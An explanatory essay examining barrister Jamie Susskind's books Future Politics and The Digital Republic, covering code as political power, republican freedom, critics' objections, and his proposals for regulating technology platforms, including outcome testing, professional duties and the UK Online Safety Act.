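# Jamie Susskind on digital power, democracy and the regulation of AI

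## How Susskind thinks computer code becomes political power

Jamie Susskind is an English barrister who writes about digital technology as a form of political power. He studied history and politics at Oxford, joined the Bar in 2013 and has held fellowships at Harvard and Cambridge. He practises commercial, employment and data law at the chambers 11KBW. He has recently represented Britain's data protection regulator against the facial-recognition company Clearview AI, and advised Ofcom, the communications regulator, in its investigation of an online suicide forum. The first of his two books on technology and politics, *Future Politics* (2018), is about the new forms of power and their effect on liberty, democracy and justice. The second, *The Digital Republic* (2022), is about how law should restrain that power.

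*Future Politics* defines politics broadly as the way people order their life together, of which parliaments are only a part. Susskind explained in an interview with the Carnegie Council, *Future Politics, with Jamie Susskind* (2018), that anyone who looks only at legislatures and their procedures will miss new kinds of power that affect freedom and justice just as deeply. In outline, he argues that digital systems are becoming more capable, more widespread and better supplied with data. People who use these systems must follow the rules in their code, live under observation and learn about the world through filters, so whoever controls the systems has power over everyone else. He expects states and large technology companies to hold more and more of that control over time. This last claim needs the most support, and Susskind's own remarks weaken it.

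### The digital lifeworld

One of the three trends behind Susskind's argument is "increasingly capable systems", his term for machines that do things people once thought needed human creativity or judgement, such as lip-reading, transcribing conversation or playing the board game Go. In a 2019 talk (NEXT Conference, *Jamie Susskind*), he dwelt on Go because within eighteen months people went from thinking that no machine could beat the masters to thinking that no human would beat the machines again.

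Susskind uses "increasingly integrated technology" to describe the spread of computers into people's physical surroundings. Computers once filled rooms and now sit behind glass screens, and he expects them to spread into buildings, appliances, clothes and even bodies, until the line between online and offline means little. In an "increasingly quantified society", devices record more and more of what people do, say and feel. In his Berggruen Institute essay *Digital Technology and Government*, Susskind estimates that two hours of present-day activity produce roughly as much data as all of human history had produced by 2003. Volume is a crude measure, since much stored data is video and duplicates. His argument depends more on the kinds of data that devices now record, including where people go, what they buy and whom they know.

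Together, these trends produce what he calls the digital lifeworld, a society in which capable machines, connected objects and recorded data shape most of daily life. Robin Luke Varghese (2026), reviewing *Future Politics* in *Philosophy in Review*, traces the term to the philosopher Edmund Husserl, who used "lifeworld" for the everyday world that people take for granted before they reflect on it.

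Susskind's argument doesn't depend on AI becoming more intelligent than humans. He left AI catastrophe mostly out of the book because he thought the subject was already popular enough and could obscure nearer problems, according to a passage quoted in Open Letters Review's *Future Politics by Jamie Susskind*. His Berggruen essay even assumes that AI will keep developing as separate tools for separate tasks. General-purpose models have made that assumption outdated, but they strengthen the trend towards capable systems, and the rest of his argument doesn't rely on the assumption.

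Susskind draws on history to explain why digital technology should change politics as well as shopping. He argues that how a society gathers, stores and communicates information is closely tied to how it governs itself. He cites the historian Harold Innis, who held that the empires of Egypt, Persia and Rome were products of writing, and he points to the upheavals in Europe that followed the printing press. These examples show that political change has often followed a change in information technology, but not which direction it will take. To explain the direction, Susskind needs an account of how the new technology gives some people power over others.

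### Force, scrutiny and perception-control

Susskind divides that power into three forms. One is force, by which he means the power of technology to make an action impossible or unavoidable. His standard example is a self-driving car that will not exceed the speed limit. A passenger rushing to a hospital in an emergency cannot choose to speed and face the consequences later, as a driver could.

Scrutiny is the power that comes from gathering data about people. In *Jamie Susskind Explains How to Use Republican Ideals to Govern Technology*, an episode of the podcast Democracy Paradox, Susskind asked listeners to think of a shared family car. Thirty years ago someone could drive it to meet a lover or buy drugs without anyone finding out. Today the car or a phone records the journey, and the risk that a partner will see the record may be enough to stop the trip, even though nobody has given an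 order. Susskind connects the idea with Michel Foucault and Jeremy Bentham, who both wrote about how observation disciplines people.

Data also helps its holders influence the people it describes. In *A conversation with Jamie Susskind on the tech revolution* (Centre for Public Impact, 2018), Susskind described governments and companies offering "tailor-made carrots and sticks". His usual illustration is Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that aimed political messages at individual voters. The affair is good evidence that campaigns wanted this kind of influence but much weaker evidence that they obtained it, because a voter can receive a tailored message and vote as before.

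Perception-control is the power to filter what people see and know. Few people witness the events they have political opinions about, so they depend on others to select what they see, and for many a news feed now does this. Susskind compares the company that ranks the feed to the chair of a meeting, whose best way to block a change is to keep it off the agenda. Newspaper editors have always had some of this power, but Coughlin (2019) writes in *Future Politics*, a review of the book, that older media filtered for a mass audience, while digital systems can filter for each person separately. Two neighbours may then see different news without either knowing what the other has missed.

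The evidence for the three forms of power is uneven. Force doesn't depend on psychology, because a car programmed to stay under the speed limit does so whatever its passenger thinks. Scrutiny and perception-control work through people's minds, and how strongly they work is an empirical question. On scrutiny, Susskind acknowledged to Democracy Paradox that it was too early to say exactly how recording changes conduct, and that norms might adapt as fast as the technology. He said some younger people post less about themselves, while others have become less easily ashamed.

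### How code differs from law

In discussing force, Susskind also draws his sharpest contrast between code and ordinary law. A library borrower could keep a book past its due date by paying a fine, and might well decide that another week with it was worth the money. A customer who rents a film online can't choose to keep it late, because it disappears from the device when the rental period ends.

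Susskind credits the idea to the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. In *The Constitution of Code* (1997), Lessig distinguished rules that threaten a penalty after the act, such as laws and social norms, from constraints that work at once, such as a person's inability to lift an elephant. He argued that code constrains people as nature does, although people write it and can rewrite it. A user without a password, for example, could not enter America Online unless the user was a hacker. Lessig expected governments to notice this and to regulate by changing code instead of punishing conduct. His example was the US Digital Telephony Act of 1994, which required telephone companies to choose a network design that made wiretapping easier.

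A few years later Lessig (2000), in *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, drew the political conclusion that keeping government out of the internet would not leave it unregulated. Programmers would still choose how much privacy or anonymity it allowed, and their incentives would guide those choices. The public could take part in the choices or leave them to the coders. Much of what Susskind says about code already appears in Lessig's argument. He also credits Lessig with the contrast between a locked door and a door with a sign reading "do not enter", though he notes that Lessig drew it in a different context.

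Susskind extends the argument beyond cyberspace. In the Berggruen essay he says that "code is law" needs updating because code now governs physical objects such as cars and can adapt, whereas the architecture Lessig described was mostly fixed. A car's top speed might vary with the weather, the traffic or the passenger's identity. On Democracy Paradox he imagined a careful driver getting a higher limit than a careless one, which a traffic law written for the average motorist cannot offer. The same flexibility would let a seller raise the price of a cold drink on a hot day.

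Susskind also compares how law and code are made. Legislatures make law in public, through elected members and recognised procedures, and anyone can read the result, whereas companies mostly write code in private, for profit, and outsiders often cannot inspect it or could not understand it if they did. At the NEXT Conference he told the story of Gordon Brown, who as British prime minister received classic films on DVD from President Obama and found at home that a regional lock, which no parliament had passed into law, stopped them from playing.

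Susskind thinks free societies have always left people some room to break the law in small ways, such as dodging a fare or not telling the tax office about a cash payment. That room disappears when code makes a rule impossible to break. Jamie Bartlett goes further in his Catholic Herald review, *Future Politics by Jamie Susskind*, arguing that people who can never do wrong can never choose to do right either, and may not develop much moral character. One can reply that speeding kills people and that a victim of tax evasion has little reason to value this leeway. But that reply doesn't address the hospital journey, where enforcing the speed limit rigidly defeats its purpose. A well-designed car might make an exception for emergencies, but its designer would then decide what counts as one.

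The speeding example covers two cases. If a car will not exceed the legal limit, its maker is enforcing a public rule more thoroughly than the police could, and the state gains power. If the maker sets its own lower limit, a private company has made a new rule for the road. Susskind mentions both possibilities, and because of them he expects governments as well as companies to gain power from code.

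### Will power concentrate?

Susskind opens the part of the book on power by predicting, in a passage Varghese quotes, that whoever commands these three kinds of technology will have power over everyone who does not, and that over time this power will gather in the state and large technology companies. The prediction does not follow from the account of code, which explains how much power a controller has over users but not how many controllers there will be. If thousands of small firms wrote the software that people rely on, each could restrict its own users, but none would have much power over society.

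Susskind offers a reason to expect fewer, larger controllers. In an interview with Borek, *The Age of Technology Requires Us All to Reimagine Politics*, he said that the market alone cannot regulate these systems, often because they establish monopolies through network effects. A service has network effects when it becomes more useful to each user as others join. Somebody who dislikes a social network's rules can leave, but their friends will not be on the rival network, so most people stay and the largest network grows larger. Coughlin reports a related argument from the book's chapters on the economy, that ownership of data, algorithms and AI systems is becoming more concentrated.

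Susskind makes a different argument about the state, which does not need network effects to become large. It already has police and courts, and digital systems extend what they can do. He calls the result the "supercharged state", whose powers to watch people and predict their behaviour go well beyond those of earlier governments. Paschal Donohoe, an Irish government minister, discussed this part of *Future Politics* in his review for The Irish Times.

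These are serious reasons, but they are about economics and institutions, as Susskind himself has said. In October 2018 he told the Centre for Public Impact that he would be reluctant to call any model of centralisation or decentralisation inevitable on technological grounds. The internet concentrated power, although many people had expected its network structure to scatter it, and he blamed "the economic system into which the internet was born". If he is right, a different economic system or different laws could have produced a different result. His prediction is therefore best read as a forecast of what happens if nobody intervenes.

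In a related criticism, Boston Review's reviewer of *Future Politics* argues that Susskind gives too little weight to business models. Underpaying drivers is not part of a ride-hailing app's technology, and YouTube's autoplay led viewers towards extremist videos because the company sold their attention to advertisers. If that is right, some of what looks like a new kind of political power is an old kind of commercial conduct, and labour or competition law might deal with much of it. Susskind answers in the book that competition law is built around markets and so misses forms of power that do not show up as market harm. This answer works well for a news feed that distorts an election without raising any price, but less well for the film rental, where a customer who dislikes the terms can go to another shop.

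Competition could therefore disperse some of this power, and so could AI models that anyone may download and run. Airbnb, for example, uses a Chinese model of this kind. A company that runs its own copy of a model does not depend on its developer for access. This counts against any simple forecast that a handful of AI developers will control everything built on their work.

Downloadable models do less for the company's own users, though. A host on Airbnb follows Airbnb's rules whichever model the company runs, and stays because of the number of guests who use the site. Downloadable models loosen the supplier's control over the company but don't weaken this network effect. People may also get the same treatment from different suppliers, since ten lenders with similar software may all turn down the same applicant. Varghese similarly argues that a technology giant that replaces a rival may distort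 people's sense of justice much as the rival did.

Another problem with Susskind's forecast that power will flow to "the state and large tech companies" is that the two are often opponents. When a government regulates a platform, or a platform resists a government's demand for data, they limit each other's power, and a country where they are rivals differs from one where they cooperate. Susskind told the Carnegie Council that it was risky both to bring powerful technologies under state control and to leave them with private firms. But his forecast comes true whichever side wins, and it is hard to say what would count against it other than a real dispersal of power to citizens and smaller organisations.

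Susskind's argument that power becomes concentrated is good where network effects are strong, as in social media. Elsewhere, concentration depends on how particular markets develop and on what governments do, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a law of digital technology.

### The remedies in *Future Politics*

Susskind sets out his remedies near the end of the book, in a chapter called "Transparency and the New Separation of Powers". Transparency means opening algorithms to examination so that people can find out how the systems that affect them work. Susskind recognises the obstacles, among them trade secrecy and the complexity of the systems, and in interviews he has been drawn to audits by a trusted outsider as a way round the secrecy. The separation of powers adapts the constitutional principle that no single branch of government should hold every power. Susskind's version aims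 to stop any one body, public or private, from monopolising the means of force, scrutiny and perception-control.

Varghese admires the book and thinks it matters more now than when it came out, but he calls these remedies thin. He asks how anyone can make an algorithm transparent when it is too complex for humans to understand. He also doubts that political institutions could enforce a separation of powers against corporations that operate outside the jurisdiction of any single state. On both points, he says, Susskind points in the right direction but leaves the hard questions unanswered.

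Susskind says in the book that he did not intend "to offer specific regulatory proposals". That is a fair defence of his case for transparency, because a principle can be sound before anyone has worked out how to apply it. It is less persuasive for the separation of powers, which is a claim about institutions and is hard to judge without knowing what they would do. An ordinary smartphone enforces rules about what its owner may install, records where the owner goes and often selects the news the owner sees. A regulator that wanted to place those functions under separate control would have to split up something people buy as a single product, and would need a reason strong enough to justify the inconvenience.

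The objection about jurisdiction is weaker than it looks, because a multinational company still has customers, staff and bank accounts in particular countries, and a government can make obeying its law a condition of doing business there. But small countries have less bargaining power, and a company may prefer to leave. Varghese's doubt about complexity is harder to answer. Susskind responds to it more fully in *The Digital Republic*, which the IET's *Book review* describes as a framework for holding those who control these systems to account. The book starts from the republican idea that nobody is free while someone else has unaccountable power over them.

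## Digital republicanism and the views it opposes

Susskind calls his position digital republicanism. The name is unrelated to the US Republican Party or to campaigns against the monarchy. He opposes "market individualism", his term for the outlook that leaves technology to markets, contracts and individual choice. He thinks this outlook has shaped the technology industry and the laws that govern it, mostly without anyone stating it as a philosophy. Its best defence therefore has to be pieced together from what its supporters commonly say.

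### The case for the market

People want different things from technology, and they usually know what they want better than an official does. Those who dislike tracking can pay for a service that doesn't track them, while others use a free one. A company that misjudges its customers loses them. New firms can try ideas without asking permission, which is valuable because regulators are no better than anyone else at guessing which ones will work. The services are also cheap. In Bristol Ideas' *Jamie Susskind In conversation with Andrew Kelly*, Susskind grants that people give up data worth little to them and get Google and Facebook for free. A company can close someone's account, but a government can imprison them, so anyone who fears power has some reason to keep it from the state.

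Susskind accepts much of this. He told Bristol Ideas that market thinking in the digital world is often fine, but that he objects to it once a technology takes on an important democratic function. On a social network that works like a market, ideas compete for attention, and a popular falsehood beats an unpopular truth even if each user has more choice.

He also denies that the industry is a lawless Wild West. Plenty of law applies to technology, he told Democracy Paradox, but much of it strengthens the companies it should restrain. His main example is the "consent trap", in which the law treats clicking "I agree" as protection for the user. Almost nobody reads the terms, he says, and most of those who do can't understand them. The few who understand them find phrases such as "we may share your data with third parties", which could mean almost anything, and nobody can negotiate the terms.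 The law handles other unequal relationships differently. A doctor owes a patient a duty of care whatever their contract says, and parents owe duties to their children without any contract.

People who hire a car without reading the contract are protected by consumer law and the hire company's reputation, and their signature adds very little. A defender of the market could point out that these customers seldom come to harm, but that is a reason to want more competition or better law, and it doesn't justify relying on consent.

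Susskind also claims that the harm data does is more political than economic. He thinks critics who complain that companies don't pay people for their data have the wrong diagnosis, because most users get a good deal economically, while privacy, liberty and democracy suffer. An example he uses to make a point about discrimination law also shows why payment wouldn't help. Facebook once patented a way to judge whether people were likely to repay a loan by looking at whether their friends had repaid theirs. A lender using such a system could refuse someone a loan because of data that other people had agreed to share, and paying those people wouldn't help the borrower. That harm is economic, though, so "collective" describes this case better than "political". "Political" suits other cases, such as a campaign that uses personal data to influence voters.

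### A kind master is still a master

Susskind takes his idea of freedom from a tradition that the Princeton philosopher Philip Pettit and the historian Quentin Skinner revived. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, goes back to the Roman contrast between a free person and a slave. A slave whose master allows wide latitude is still a slave, because everything the slave does depends on the master's permission. Pettit's modern example is a worker who can speak about politics at election time only because the employer, who could fire the worker for it, chooses not to.

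Pettit says an agent dominates a person when it has the power to interfere in the person's choice more or less at will, whether or not it ever does. An agent interferes by removing an option, replacing it (for instance by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Pettit considers such power a serious wrong only when it reaches the basic liberties, such as speaking, associating with others, moving house and making contracts. He thinks people have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

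Much of Pettit's theory fits digital technology well. He allows that a collective body such as a company can dominate, and that people can be dominated without knowing it, as a user might be by a ranking system they have never heard of. But he also holds that the dominating party must know it has the power. If a company's engineers had no idea that their feed could swing an election, the company would not be dominating voters in that respect, however large the effect. The theory therefore applies better to deliberate control by owners than to the accidental effects of systems that nobody fully understands.

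Susskind concentrates on the power of platform owners. Republicans, he told Democracy Paradox, wanted to abolish the arbitrary power of kings, slave owners and husbands, rather than have it used more kindly. When Elon Musk bid for Twitter in 2022, he told the US financial regulator that free speech was a "societal imperative" and that the platform needed to change. Commentators asked whether he understood free speech and would do a good job. In *Digital Technology Demands A New Political Philosophy*, an essay for Noema magazine, Susskind asked instead why Musk or Facebook's founder Mark Zuckerberg should have that power at all.

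Twitter's history before Musk took over also supports Susskind's argument. Shortly before the 2020 US presidential election, Twitter blocked users from posting links to a New York Post article about Hunter Biden. People who trusted the old managers and distrusted Musk, or the reverse, were disagreeing about who would use this power over users more kindly.

According to Susskind, the Romans feared unaccountable power both in the hands of the state, which they called *imperium*, and in the hands of private people and companies, which they called *dominium*. He finds the same two fears among the American founders, quoting James Madison on the need to guard one part of society against injustice by another. He uses this history to answer the market individualist who would rather trust companies than governments. He accepts that distrust of the state is sound, but argues that it is no reason to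 worry less about private power.

### Facebook's vote

A company might try to answer the republican complaint by giving its users a say. In February 2009, for example, Facebook announced that users could comment and vote on its governing documents (Facebook 2009). A vote would bind the company only if 30% of users took part. In the first vote, that April, 0.32% of roughly 200 million users did, and about three-quarters of them preferred the new documents to the old. Facebook then said it would ignore the threshold and treat the result as valid, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009).

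The vote that Susskind discusses took place in December 2012. He says that Facebook eventually stopped holding such votes, but *Facebook vote ends experiment with democracy* (2012) reported that this vote was partly about ending them. Writing for the company in *Our Site Governance Vote*, Schrage (2012) gave an audited count of 668,872 voters, of whom 589,141, or 88%, wanted to keep the existing documents. Facebook by then had more than a billion users, so a binding result needed over 300 million votes, which Susskind points out was far more than India's prime minister had received at a general election. This time Facebook held to the threshold and went ahead with its changes.

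Facebook could reasonably argue that the vote was a poor basis for speaking on behalf of a billion people, since it had emailed its users about it and fewer than one in a thousand took part. But a 30% threshold is demanding even for a real electorate. When Bristol voted in 2022 to abolish its elected mayor, turnout was below 29%, so Facebook's rule would have made that result advisory too. The company had also applied the rule only when voters disagreed with it, waiving the threshold when they agreed.

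Facebook followed its published rules both times, which makes the case useful to a republican. The company wrote the question, set the quorum, decided whether to honour a result that missed it, and could end the voting. A higher turnout might have saved the old documents in 2012, but users would still have voted only because Facebook allowed it. To hold Facebook to account, they would have needed a right to vote that the company could not withdraw on its own. Susskind says much the same of Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews some of the company's decisions and exists because the company chose to create it.

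### The four principles

Susskind turns the philosophy into four principles. The preservation principle is that the democratic state must survive. The domination principle is that lawmakers should reduce the unaccountable power of digital technology. The democracy principle is that powerful technologies should, as far as possible, reflect the moral and civic values of the people who live under them. The parsimony principle limits the state, so that regulation doesn't simply move unaccountable power from companies to governments.

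Susskind's principles can conflict. A government that wants to protect an election from foreign interference may ask for wide powers to watch what people post, which sets preservation against parsimony. A regulator strong enough to discipline the largest companies is also strong enough to bully them, or their users through them. Susskind wants to restrain both state and corporate power, but his principles don't determine how much of one to accept in order to reduce the other.

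The democracy principle raises a different problem. Susskind illustrates the principle with Holocaust denial, which is unlawful in France and lawful in the United States, and asks why a French user should live under American speech norms. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, an article on AI and republican freedom, objects that Susskind conflates democracy with republican freedom, since a democratic majority's moral standards may themselves dominate a minority. Pettit, as Hamilton reads him, values democracy because it protects people from domination, so that protection should come first when the two conflict. Susskind calls the survival of the democratic state the most basic goal of digital republicanism, but this doesn't settle the conflict. He could settle it by letting communities choose their own rules only within limits set by everyone's basic liberties. France and the United States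 could then still differ over hate speech, but neither could let a majority silence a minority's political speech.

### Rival digital philosophies

Susskind expects several schools of thought about technology to emerge in this century's politics, though he admits that only their outlines are visible so far. Digital libertarians want the market to run the digital world with as little government as possible. Their approach addresses domination by the state (*imperium*) but ignores domination by private parties (*dominium*). Digital liberals rely on individual rights and consent. Digital republicans also value rights but doubt that consent means much between unequal parties.

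Digital socialists would put the most powerful technologies under common ownership. A republican would ask who manages the property once everybody owns it, since a ministry that runs a social network may be as hard to challenge as a billionaire who does. Digital nationalists see technology as a means to national greatness. They may restrain companies, especially foreign ones, but they have no particular reason to restrain their own government.

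*Future Politics* describes two more views. Digital paternalism would let technology steer people away from choices that harm them. It is the clearest opposite of republicanism because it judges power by how kindly someone uses it. Digital confederalism would protect freedom by letting people move between systems until they find one whose rules they like. This is a more serious rival to republicanism, since a system has little power over people who can easily leave it.

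Hamilton gives two reasons why leaving may not be enough. Some services, such as Google's email and document storage, are very hard to avoid because they are so much a part of working life. And a person who quits social media still lives under politicians whom other users helped elect. The first problem would shrink if people could take their contacts and files with them, but the second would remain however easy leaving became.

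### Are technology companies political powers?

In his Noema essay, Susskind asks whether powerful technologies are fundamentally economic and should be governed by market principles, or political and should be governed by democratic ones. In her Boston Review essay on *Future Politics*, Clara Hendrickson traces many of the industry's harms to business models and warns against the political answer. She observes that technology companies like to present themselves as civic institutions. Zuckerberg has called Facebook "more like a government than a traditional company", and Airbnb's head of policy has said that it is "democratizing capitalism". When New York capped the number of ride-hailing cars, a vice-president of Lyft complained on behalf of communities of colour. Hendrickson thinks this image has protected the companies from scrutiny, and that Susskind risks reinforcing it by treating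 them as something other than ordinary businesses.

This criticism is shrewd but narrower than it first appears. Hendrickson was writing about the earlier book, before Susskind had worked out his republican theory. She doesn't argue that competition law is enough, and says it is too early to know what will work. She also accepts that the companies have unusual influence. After President Trump's travel ban, Google employees discussed changing search functions to direct users to pro-immigration groups. Hendrickson shares their politics but still calls such concentrated influence a new challenge for democracy.

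Her account and Susskind's are usually compatible. The profit motive may explain why a company promotes extremist videos, and the lack of accountability explains why it can keep doing so. Competition law can help with the lack of accountability where rivals offer a real alternative. If a regulator split a large social network into five, users could more easily leave a bad owner, but each owner could still bury a story the night before an election. So it makes little sense to classify whole companies as economic or political, when one company may both sell goods and control what voters see.

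### Does unused power make people less free?

The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reject the republican definition of freedom. They defend negative liberty, the absence of obstacles that other people create. Republicans say this view can't explain what is wrong with having a kind master. Kramer (2010), in *Freedom and the Rule of Law*, answers that it can, once one counts combinations of actions as well as single ones. A servant may be able to insult the master or keep the job, but not both. Domination therefore removes options even when nobody is punished. Carter concludes that comparisons of people's freedom come out very similar under both definitions, so republicans don't need a new one.

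In their account, people under arbitrary power are less free because interference is more likely, and they would lose little freedom if it were almost certain never to happen. Kramer imagines a person strong enough to dominate everyone nearby, but so shy and reclusive that he never will. Nobody adjusts their behaviour to please him. Kramer believes republicans must say that this recluse has severely reduced his neighbours' freedom, which he thinks is absurd.

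Republicans reply that freedom shouldn't depend on somebody else's good character. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit answers a different critic, Niko Kolodny, but his argument bears on the recluse. He distinguishes the possibility that someone might gain power over a person from the case where someone already has it. Both give more reason to worry the more likely interference is. Only existing power gives a further reason to worry, which remains however unlikely that power is to be used. This explains what republicans believe, but it will hardly persuade Kramer, who wants to know what the recluse's neighbours have lost.

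Freedom cannot require that interference be impossible, because any passer-by might stab a pedestrian. Republicans therefore say it requires that nobody be able to interfere with impunity, and critics ask how reliable the punishment has to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003), which Carter co-wrote and revised in 2026, describes a newer reply by Sean Ingham and Frank Lovett. They ask whether anyone would behave differently after learning for certain that a powerful person was harmless. In a patriarchal society, news that a particular husband is benevolent matters, because employers might then offer his wife a job. In a society where people already expect husbands not to interfere, the same news changes nothing, and she is free. Critics respond that this reintroduces probability in different terms. The encyclopedia calls the dispute unresolved.

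Musk's bid for Twitter is much closer to the patriarchal husband than to the recluse. People speculated about his character because it would affect what they could say and who would hear it. Susskind also gives a reason for concern that rests on probability, which Carter and Kramer can accept. Nobody knows how today's owners will behave later, who will replace them, or what technologies they will control. His case for regulating the largest platforms therefore holds even if the republican definition of freedom is wrong. The definitions matter more to a regulator with a small budget, who must choose between a company that is likely to do modest harm and one that could do great harm but probably won't.

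Recent work on AI raises the same problem. Hamilton describes how Victor Miller used ChatGPT to create a chatbot candidate for mayor, and how OpenAI blocked his access to try to end the bid. A company had tried to decide who could run in an election, and voters had no say in its decision. Hamilton also discusses Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, who argue that automated government could reduce domination because algorithms have no will of their own and leave officials less discretion. They add that citizens must be able to challenge the results. Otherwise an algorithm, such as one a bank uses for lending, may carry out the wishes of the people who built it.

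Hamilton goes too far, however, in his response to evidence that social media algorithms radicalise people less than many feared. He argues that their potential to influence society compromises freedom whether or not they radicalise anyone, but this holds only if the potential is real. Studies of how a feed works today don't refute him, because they can't show what its owner could do by changing it. But if no change to the feed could alter what people believe, its owner would have no power over their beliefs to be held accountable for.

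## The laws and institutions he proposes

Susskind's earliest remedy was to make technology companies disclose their rules. In September 2018 Jack Dorsey, then Twitter's chief executive, told the US Congress that the company's algorithms had unfairly filtered 600,000 accounts out of timelines and search results. *What we need from social media is transparency, not apologies* (Susskind, 2018) argued that people who debate politics on a platform should know its rules beforehand, rather than wait for its managers to admit mistakes. Twitter told users that it chose tweets based on the accounts and posts they engaged with, "and much more". Susskind objected most to the last phrase, because nobody can judge a system from a partial list of the factors it uses.

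Industry insiders replied that competition made disclosure unnecessary, since people could choose a forum as they choose a gym. Susskind answered that users can't choose well when they don't know which tweets they aren't shown, and that network effects keep them on the largest platform. When people sort themselves by taste, they end up debating people who already agree with them. Lurid fake news also attracts attention without helping anyone deliberate. Disclosure would inform users but do little about the other problems he lists.

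It would also do little where the code is too complex to follow, as Varghese objected. *The Digital Republic* has a better answer, which is to hold companies responsible for what their systems do even when nobody can explain how the systems do it. Susskind calls his proposals a menu, because robots and social networks need different rules.

### Testing what a system does

Susskind told Democracy Paradox that regulators should test certain products and license those that pass, much as they do with food and buildings. For a recruitment system, testers could compare how different groups of applicants fare over a long period. A system that did well would receive a kitemark, a stamp of official approval.

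In an invented example, a hiring system accepts 200 of 1,000 applicants from group A (20%) and 120 of 1,000 from group B (12%), so an applicant from group B is only 60% as likely to succeed. If both groups had the same chance, luck would produce a gap this wide about once in a million times. A tester can work this out without reading the code. With 50 applicants from each group, and 10 and 6 acceptances, the rates would still be 20% and 12%, but luck would produce such a gap about a third of the time. Outcome tests therefore work much better on large employers than on small ones.

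The test doesn't show what caused the gap. Suppose the job requires a driving licence, which everyone in group A has but only 600 people in group B have. Then the system accepted 20% of the qualified applicants from each group, and the licence requirement explains the whole gap. An investigator would next ask whether the job really needs a licence.

The test also can't show whether the system treated any one applicant unfairly. At group A's rate, the system would have accepted 80 more people from group B. But it rejected 880 people from that group, and the totals don't show which 80 of them would have been accepted.

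Susskind would shift the burden of proof to the operator once a rejected applicant had used the figures to make a credible allegation of discrimination. The operator would then have to show that its system obeyed the law, and could not defend itself by saying that the system was too opaque to explain. If a company can't show that its product is lawful, he says, "the problem is with the system, not with the law". As evidence, the operator might point to the licence, or rerun old applications after removing the details that reveal a person's group.

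This is a sensible rule, and British equality law already shifts the burden once a claimant has proved facts that suggest discrimination. But the applicant needs the figures to prove those facts, and the operator holds them. The rule will therefore help few people unless a regulator can inspect the records or the law makes companies disclose them. Susskind also says that a kitemark would make it very unlikely that a system had discriminated against a particular person. That claim is too strong if testers have checked only the overall results for each sex, because a system could accept men and women equally often while rejecting most mothers. A certificate should count in the operator's favour without settling the case.

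Some unfairness falls outside discrimination law. Susskind mentions a finding that drivers with Hotmail addresses are apparently twice as likely to crash, and asks whether an insurer should be allowed to charge them more. An email provider isn't a protected characteristic like race or age. An outcome test could measure the difference in price, but a legislature would have to decide whether that difference was acceptable.

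### Duties, inspectors and appeals

Susskind, a barrister, would put duties like those of his own profession on senior people in the technology industry and on those who design algorithms that decide who gets a job, a mortgage or insurance. They would have to act with integrity and be "fit and proper" for the role. Because these duties are general, they would apply to a new technology as soon as somebody built it. Susskind told Bristol Ideas that technology companies misdescribe the professions when they say they should regulate themselves as doctors and lawyers do. His own regulator can fine him or end his career if he breaks its code.

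In *Licensing AI Engineers*, the security expert Schneier (2024) saw the appeal of a similar proposal to license people who build commercial AI products, but doubted it was feasible. His doubt applies more to engineers than to executives. Hundreds of people in several countries may work on a large system, and it is hard to say which of them caused a fault. A company has few directors, and they can't easily claim that somebody else was in charge.

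Susskind also wants regulators with the staff and legal powers to investigate companies and test their products. He told Bristol Ideas that they would try to anticipate problems instead of only responding after something went wrong. People could appeal against important decisions, which matters because an outcome test can't show whether a particular applicant was wrongly rejected. But appeals can't deal with harm to society as a whole. If social networks together made democratic debate worse, no single user could show a court much personal loss, so Susskind would rely on enforceable standards for such harms.

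The obvious danger is industry capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. Susskind also worries about capture and attributes it partly to governments' lack of resources. Companies can outspend regulators in court and hire away their best scientists. More money would help, but regulators would still depend on companies for information about the companies' own products, and a certification scheme would increase that dependence.

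Others worry that regulation will hinder innovation. Susskind replies that minimum standards encourage companies to compete to exceed them, and that people trust a restaurant more when it has a hygiene certificate. He is right that regulation and innovation can go together, but these examples don't show that they will in software. A company may change its software every week and need a new test each time, whereas a drug stays the same after approval. Large companies can afford this repeated testing more easily than new companies can. Two political scientists who reviewed the book agreed that people need protection from technological domination, but thought Susskind sometimes gave too little weight to people's power to experiment with new ways of living.

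### A plan for social media

In a 2022 article for Time, Susskind applied these ideas to social media. He proposed that lawmakers first rank platforms by the risk they pose to society. Hobby forums and fan sites would face few rules, since users can easily leave them and the harm they do seldom spreads. The largest platforms would face the most rules, but size would not be the only test, because a small site can become a centre of extremism.

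Parliament would then set aims, such as reducing harassment or foreign interference in elections, and each risky platform would need reasonable systems for meeting them. The company would choose the methods and the regulator would judge whether they were adequate. A company that failed could face serious fines, and major misconduct could be a crime. A platform whose systems the regulator had certified would enjoy broad immunity from lawsuits by individual users.

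Susskind rejects policing individual posts because platforms handle too many to avoid mistakes. He quotes Monika Bickert, a Facebook executive, who pointed out that a company reviewing 100,000 items a day with 99% accuracy may still make 1,000 mistakes. Facebook hosts billions of new posts a day. A law that punished every mistake would punish even a very careful company and give it a strong reason to delete anything doubtful.

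He also argues that this approach would protect against state censorship, since no official would rule on particular posts. The protection is real but incomplete, because a regulator needs some view of what counts as misinformation to decide whether a platform has adequate systems for removing vaccine misinformation, one of Susskind's own examples. Joshua Huminski, reviewing the book for Diplomatic Courier, complained that Susskind doesn't fully address how to determine what is true. The risk of censorship is lowest where the law already defines the harm, as with child abuse images, and highest where the speech is lawful.

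Susskind criticises Section 230, the US law that shields platforms from many lawsuits, for protecting companies that no longer need it. The immunity he proposes is an improvement because it would be conditional. But it might also leave people whom a certified platform had badly failed with no claim against it, so the scheme would need to preserve some right of appeal.

### The Online Safety Act in practice

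Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 takes a similar approach, though without the certified immunity. It makes platforms assess risks and run systems to reduce them, and it lets Ofcom fine a company up to 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue. Susskind has been involved in its enforcement, advising Ofcom in the suicide forum investigation.

Ofcom has found it much easier to impose fines than to collect them. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, Ofcom's head of online safety reported 31 fines against 11 providers, worth over £7 million (Griffiths, 2026). Only two providers had paid, and their £135,000 was less than 2% of the total. Most of the early cases involved small, risky services based overseas. If a company has assets in Britain, Ofcom can get a court judgment and send bailiffs. Otherwise it has to find the owners and their money abroad, and a foreign court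 may not recognise the British judgment.

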